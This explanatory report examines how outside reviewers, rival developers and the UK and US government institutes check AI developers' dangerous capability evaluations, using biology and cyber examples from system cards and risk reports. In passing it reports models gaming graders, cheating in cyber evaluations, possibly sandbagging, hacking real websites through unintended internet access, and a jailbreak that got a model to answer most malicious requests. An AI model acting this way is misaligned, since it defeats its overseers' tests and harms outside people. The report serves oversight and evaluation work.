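# Who re-runs dangerous capability evaluations that AI developers report on themselves

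## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what counts as re-running one?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their most advanced models and publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The results matter because the companies have tied decisions to them. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes as triggers for extra scrutiny, extra safeguards or both. (The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers.)

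Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators do the testing. In a self-assessment, the developer runs the evaluation, interprets the results and publishes the conclusion. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are non-government organisations that test models or review claims by agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid.

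### From a threat to a judgement

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the process to four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Real evaluations have a few more components. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a biology example that shows most of them.

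Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, roughly an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic uses stand-ins such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images.

The evaluator also chooses which version of the model to test. A public model tends to refuse questions like these, and the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier safeguards-off model, which never or only occasionally refuses harmful requests. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scoring rule here averages results over all trials. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and Anthropic counts any score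 at or above 0.221 as notable because that was the average of the human experts who took the test.

The last step is the judgement, which the score of 0.58 alone did not settle. On two longer virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. On a test of evading DNA synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even Anthropic's "low concern" level. Anthropic also doubts that the grading of that test tracks real biological success. It concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and it applies the matching safeguards because it had already treated weaker models as having the capability.

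### The score and the judgement are separate claims

A score is a claim about how one version of a model performed on one set of tasks in one harness. It can be right even if the judgement about what people could do with the model in the real world is wrong, and vice versa.

A score can be wrong because the harness breaks, the grader has a bug, or the test questions appeared in the training data. A model can also reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the test to get a high score without doing the task, or sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluators may also put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. The harness and the budget for each attempt both affect the result.

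A small change to a test can change its scores, as happened with Anthropic's virology test. The company had recently updated the test to support newer models' thinking settings. Under the old version, its model Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new version, the order reversed, with Mythos 5 at 0.59 and Opus 5 at 0.55. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and that seems right for this threshold, since all four scores are far above 0.221. But for a model within a few hundredths of the threshold, the version of the test could determine whether it scored above or below it.

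OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and added assessments led by human experts. It then judged that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold that covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That judgement could be sound even if contamination inflated the ExploitBench score.

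The opposite case, where someone draws a mistaken judgement from a correct score, is harder to spot. Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions that must hold for a low score to be reassuring: the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was adequate. The assumption about proxies is demanding because it requires success at the proxy to be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a model could fail the test and still help an attacker by a route that nobody tested. A high score can also mislead if it reflects knowledge of textbook microbiology and not the ability to make anything.

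There is no formula for getting from one claim to the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* says that one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what level of performance really lowers the barriers to harm. Developers sometimes admit this difficulty. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, but wrote that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

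### Four ways to check a result

Someone who doubts a published result can review the developer's report, re-analyse its raw data, re-run its test, or test the same claim independently. People often call all four "third-party evaluation", but each catches different mistakes.

**Review** means checking the argument and evidence without testing the model. It is good at catching conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. One example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR pointed out that the lowest answer available on the key question was a chance below 50%, which is a far weaker claim than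 "very low". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report of such automation.

That review also depended on material outsiders could not see. Anthropic's report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one respondent had never directly answered the question, which made the statement inaccurate.

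Reviewers who have only the public text can check less. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong forum post, accepts Anthropic's finding that the model falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget on one biological design task, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. They could not settle the point without more data. Even a reviewer who has every document will miss faults that appear only when someone runs the test.

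**Re-analysis of raw data** examines the records behind the scores. These are mostly transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, ideally with its reasoning traces (its written intermediate reasoning, which developers often hide from ordinary users). Reviewing old transcripts has revealed problems that the scores alone did not show. CAISI built a tool to search its own past evaluations and found agents that had obtained solutions or gamed the grader. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a similar review of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals and faults in tool use. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that its team discovered a design flaw in one agent's software only after it had finished evaluating the agent.

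*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that re-grading a saved run is a new measurement, which can itself go wrong. In one of its cases, re-grading changed scores by between −7 and +2.5 points on a set of airline tasks, and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks, because the new code applied new criteria or rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. These benchmarks did not test for dangerous capabilities, but the same errors could occur when re-grading tests that do. Re-analysis is also limited to the attempts that the developer made. Transcripts may show that a model ran out of budget, but not what it would have done with more.

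**A re-run** repeats the developer's own test on the same model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this replication testing and recommends it especially for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Re-runs can expose errors in the original set-up, as well as scores that depend on the exact wording of a prompt or on a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The Forum gives no worked example of a re-run, so it is hard to say how often they happen. The checker needs a near-identical model and full documentation, including the prompts and scoring rubrics. Small differences between the original and repeated scores prove little, because models do not answer the same way every time.

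A re-run repeats any flaws in the original evaluation's design. Anyone who re-ran ExploitBench on Astra would presumably get a score near 100% again and learn nothing about contamination. Developers have also promised little about third-party replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this criterion because it contains no explicit commitment to have evaluations replicated, except as part of a deeper assessment that the company's own safety group may request.

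**An independent test** examines the same claim with tasks and methods that someone other than the developer has chosen. Because it does not share the developer's design, it can reveal contaminated questions, weak elicitation or a badly chosen proxy. It is poorly suited to explaining why its results differ from the developer's. For example, the security company Irregular ran its own tasks on Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but says the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, described working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings may be true, since "hardened" may cover different targets and the harness or budget may have differed, but the two results alone are not enough to identify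 the reason.

Agreement between different methods is more informative, and the Forum rightly treats it as grounds for more confidence. But two evaluators can still overlook the same threat, or the model can sandbag in both evaluations.

The Forum sorts third-party work by function, and its categories only partly match these four. *Confirmation* means checking whether the developer's own assessment is sound. It includes re-runs, reviews of the test's design, and reviews of the reasoning from results to conclusions. Re-analysis of raw data would also belong here, though the Forum does not list it separately. *Robustness* means applying different methods to the same safety claims. It includes independent tests and also attempts to break a model's safeguards, which test something other than what the model can do. *Supplementation* means outside experts help the developer design or staff its own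 assessments. This may well improve the tests, but it does not check them. If a system card credits a biosecurity firm with building a test, that does not mean anyone has confirmed the result.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is not dangerous, it releases the model with too few safeguards. Any attack that follows will harm people who had no say in the test and may never have used the product.

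A false alarm burdens the developer and its customers instead. OpenAI's handling of Astra illustrates that burden, whether or not the alarm was justified. On August 7, 2026, with testing still under way, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or block legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Biologists face a similar burden, because Anthropic restricts access to some biology research capabilities in Mythos 5.1, although it judged the model to be below CB-2.

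If a false alarm delays a release, the developer bears much of the loss, while outsiders bear most of the harm when an evaluation misses a dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the developer's position a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may lean towards testing too much, because it is worse to miss a harmful capability than to run extra tests. That reasoning is fair when extra testing is the only downside, but it doesn't cover false alarms that delay a release.

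A "not dangerous" finding close to a threshold is therefore the result that most needs an outside check. The kind of check matters a great deal here, because if the developer mistakenly gave the model too little time or too few tools, a re-run with the same setup will produce the same reassuring score.

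## What do developers' own reports let a reader check?

Most people who doubt a "not dangerous" finding can consult only the developer's published documents. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report that covers its current models together, takes their safeguards into account and argues for an overall level of risk.

### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

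At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who make this decision work for the company that built the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft, and the company usually asks some outsiders it trusts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

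OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. The company compares scores with "indicative thresholds", but its framework also allows holistic judgment based on all the evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its 2025 framework, internal councils review the company's response when a model comes close to one.

Outside firms build some of the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, notes that the biosecurity firm SecureBio helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. It also notes that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones, although the threshold includes both. A careful reader can find this sort of gap in a system card without special access.

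The companies also write the thresholds. Between its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the research wording is fine but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. Anthropic's board must approve such changes and the company publishes a log of them, so readers can at least see when a threshold has changed.

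### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14 and describes the company's models as of July 15, the longest gap the policy allows. After a summary and a list of policy changes, it has a section on each of three threats: models that act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among them, which thezvi finds odd. Another section covers the benefits Anthropic sees in its work and problems in its own practice, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

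A reader can assess much of the argument in the section on misaligned models from the text alone. Anthropic breaks the argument into eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to work through a harmful plan without writing any of it down. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. It also lists the argument's limitations and includes a critique of the assessment, written by its own model, Claude. It concludes that the risk is "low", up from "very low" in February.

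Anthropic states the steps of its argument separately, so a reader can accept some and reject others. thezvi accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 6, that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. He argues, without needing access to the model, that if the company had failed to notice the problem, it probably wouldn't have done much to contain it.

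But a reader can't find out what Anthropic left out. In the section on weapons, the company disclosed that its filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody outside the company could have worked this out from the earlier system cards.

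Anthropic's policy lets it redact its reports for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, though this doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

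Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that the model has not, it is not required to have anyone outside the company review that conclusion.

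As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026, according to Anthropic's policy updates. It did not do so for the August report, according to thezvi. METR did review the misalignment section, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

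### What a report must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what readers need to interpret results from benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items in six groups, but at most 23 apply to a typical test because some are alternatives.

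| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat that the test relates to; which results would count for or against the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions and the scoring method; how the grading criteria were written and checked; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for a grading model, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
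| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were active and any adjustments for them; the elicitation methods in detail |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how well they did, how their test differed and how the evaluators got their best work; if there were none, why not, and some other comparison |
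| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it, and whether the developer wrote that down in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpretation before release; any notable disagreements |

The elicitation items matter most when the result is reassuring, because a low score means little if the model refused or had poor tools. The item on what would have changed the conclusion is also important, because without it a developer can decide after seeing a worrying score that the test was not very informative.

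Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Even the best practice from all three companies combined at least partly met only 16 of 23 items, eight of them fully. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete results that would have overturned the conclusion.

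Some of these omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio ran the version that asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the harder version.

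These scores are a poor guide to the system cards of 2026. The three reports came out before the standard did, and Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 does give an expert baseline, a level of concern and the model version for its virology test. Reed and colleagues say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

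Even full marks would not make a result replicable because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, a test may use a private model, private software or private questions. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because a model without safeguards is dangerous to share and published questions can end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

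Models and descriptions of how they were tested can also change. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos 5, which had described a grading change on a benchmark called BenchCAD that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test. Anyone who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic, with no way of knowing it.

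### Evidence that only the developer can gather

Outsiders have the least evidence to check on automated AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for this capability if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Judging this second condition requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

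METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report for its small sample and framing, as well as its coarse answer options. It also noted that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. Employees also know that a high estimate could bring their company closer to expensive security measures, which may affect their answers.

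METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. The August report has some evidence of this kind. In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model has to find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

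An answer on CoBench is easier to check than an employee's impression of their own productivity. But Anthropic chose the problems, the filter and the 85% mark, and the problems come from its private records. An outsider could not re-run the test on Model 2 unless Anthropic supplied both the test and the model.

### Tests by a rival and reviews of method

One partial remedy is for developers to test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions on a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated users who wanted help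 with serious harm.

A rival has the skill to run difficult tests and little reason to judge the other company's model too favorably. But this exercise mostly measured how the models behaved, and provided little evidence of how much they could help someone build a weapon. Neither company checked the other's finding that a model fell below a capability threshold. The models were also already public, and a company would presumably be more reluctant to give a competitor an unreleased one.

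OpenAI tried another remedy before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 by asking outsiders to criticise its method while there was still time to change it. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download it and train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold.

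METR (2025) reviewed the method without testing the model. It read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an older model, o4-mini, that had gone through similar training. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI listed which ones it had adopted in an appendix to the model card. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight, possibly because METR considered one only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for additional tests.

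METR marked six recommendations as urgent and considers five of them implemented. The most useful was probably the request for more checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA could have decided whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and re-ran all the models. OpenAI also added training data with deliberate errors in biology protocols, showed how results on one test changed with more computing power, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. It also provided data that helped separate refusals from a lack of ability.

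The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore help improve the tests, but neither METR nor the public could check whether the results should have led to a different classification. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

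### The case for self-assessment

The gpt-oss tests also show why developers should do much of this work themselves. OpenAI used its own training systems to raise the model's capabilities as far as it could, and few outside organisations could have matched this. Developers know how they trained a model and which settings suit it. They can also test versions that exist for only a few days during training, or that never leave the company.

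Anthropic now reviews models before using them widely inside the company, and thezvi notes that even this internal review is short and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. An outsider who first needed a contract, an account and a briefing would find it hard to keep up. Giving outsiders access also raises a security concern, because each additional organisation that holds a safeguards-off model or a set of weapons questions could leak them.

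Self-assessment can also be candid. thezvi, who disputes much of Anthropic's argument, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, including some alarming facts. But a developer's access to its own records only helps if it reviews them. He points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company had the records all along but did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review them.

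## Which evaluations do government institutes run themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, mostly run tests of their own choosing. Their 2026 reports on named models contain one clear re-run of a developer's test, in which CAISI repeated a science benchmark to check that it had set up a Chinese model correctly. The institutes usually run a different test on a related question, most often about cyberattacks, rather than repeat a company's dangerous capability test.

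### Access by agreement

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is a directorate of a government department and reports having more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere have each signed a memorandum of understanding that AISI describes as a basis for working together. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing high-risk capabilities.

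These agreements give AISI no power to demand a model or to stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both as gaps in UK law. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or that anyone will act when it and the company disagree about a model's safety.

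The US body also began as an AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It published most of its evaluations as CAISI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. American developers share their models with it voluntarily.

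The White House has more influence over releases than the testers do. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, but a company may see little difference between such a request and a formal approval requirement.

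In September 2026 the White House also interrupted AISI's access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The administration then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

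Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The interruption was short, but Mythos 5.1 was the model that Anthropic thought might have crossed its CB-1 threshold. The UK's testers could not examine it early and had no legal power to require early access.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has legal powers to evaluate them that neither institute has. In 2025 the Commission sought some of the expertise from outside, inviting bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help model risks and build evaluations on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office has mainly published guidance and a code of practice for developers, not tests of named models.

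Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI. An international network of these institutes has published joint tests of AI agents, most recently in July 2025 on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These tests were meant to improve testing methods, so they are weak evidence about any particular company's claims.

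### AISI's tests of American models

AISI and the US institute agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published two joint evaluations that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both companies supplied their models before release. AISI has since published cyber results for several American models under its own name.

The most detailed of these is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which came out about a week after Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. One of AISI's two kinds of test was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results over five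 runs.

The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack over many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

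AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because its test ranges had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. It expects that the scores would have been higher with a larger computing budget.

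Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought AISI's results backed up Anthropic's claims about how good the model was at finding security flaws. That seems right for the broad claim, because AISI used its own tasks, and a company can't tune its model or set-up to tasks it has never seen. But using different tasks also means that AISI didn't check Anthropic's own scores, so its report wouldn't reveal a bug in Anthropic's harness.

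In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both versions had the same name, so anyone comparing a government result with a system card must check which version each one describes.

AISI also ran its own cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring. AISI called it one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its cyber ranges from start to finish. This fits OpenAI's general description of the model as capable, but it does not establish whether OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the right side of a capability threshold, because AISI's ranges and OpenAI's thresholds measure different things.

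AISI runs the same tasks on every developer's models, which lets it follow the trend across companies. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Readers can't make this comparison from a single system card, because each developer chooses its own tests and settings.

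Government testers can make the same errors as developers. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also failed to contain some of its tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI admitted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organisations during cyber testing. AISI changed its procedures afterwards. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model with its safeguards off might reasonably ask about this incident first.

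### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Since CAISI took that name in June 2025, its published evaluations of individual models have covered Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with American models for comparison.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced in September 2025 that CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The American models responded to 8%.

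CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included both a re-run and independent tests. DeepSeek had published scores that put V4 roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then repeated GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that DeepSeek had used as a benchmark, to rule out errors in its set-up, and reproduced the company's result.

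CAISI's wider set of tests gave a different picture. On those, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap between V4 and the American models depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the model does | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
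| PortBench (private) | Rewrites programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hard capture-the-flag challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on any task Opus 4.6 had about three times V4's odds and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds.

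DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score held up, but the overall impression its benchmarks gave did not. Re-running only the company's tests would not have revealed this. The cause is harder to identify. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have seen some public questions in training. CAISI's harness may also have suited V4 less well. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look weak.

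This disagreement, however, was about general ability, and CAISI's combined figure gives mathematics as much weight as cyber. The developer also claimed more ability than the government found, which is less worrying than claiming less. None of these published evaluations includes the more dangerous case, in which a government test puts a model above a threshold that its developer said it had not reached.

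AISI and CAISI worked together again in July 2026 to assess Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, the public test on which OpenAI's Astra scored 100%.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it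 from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably do not explain its lower scores. The institutes did not compare their results with any claim by Moonshot.

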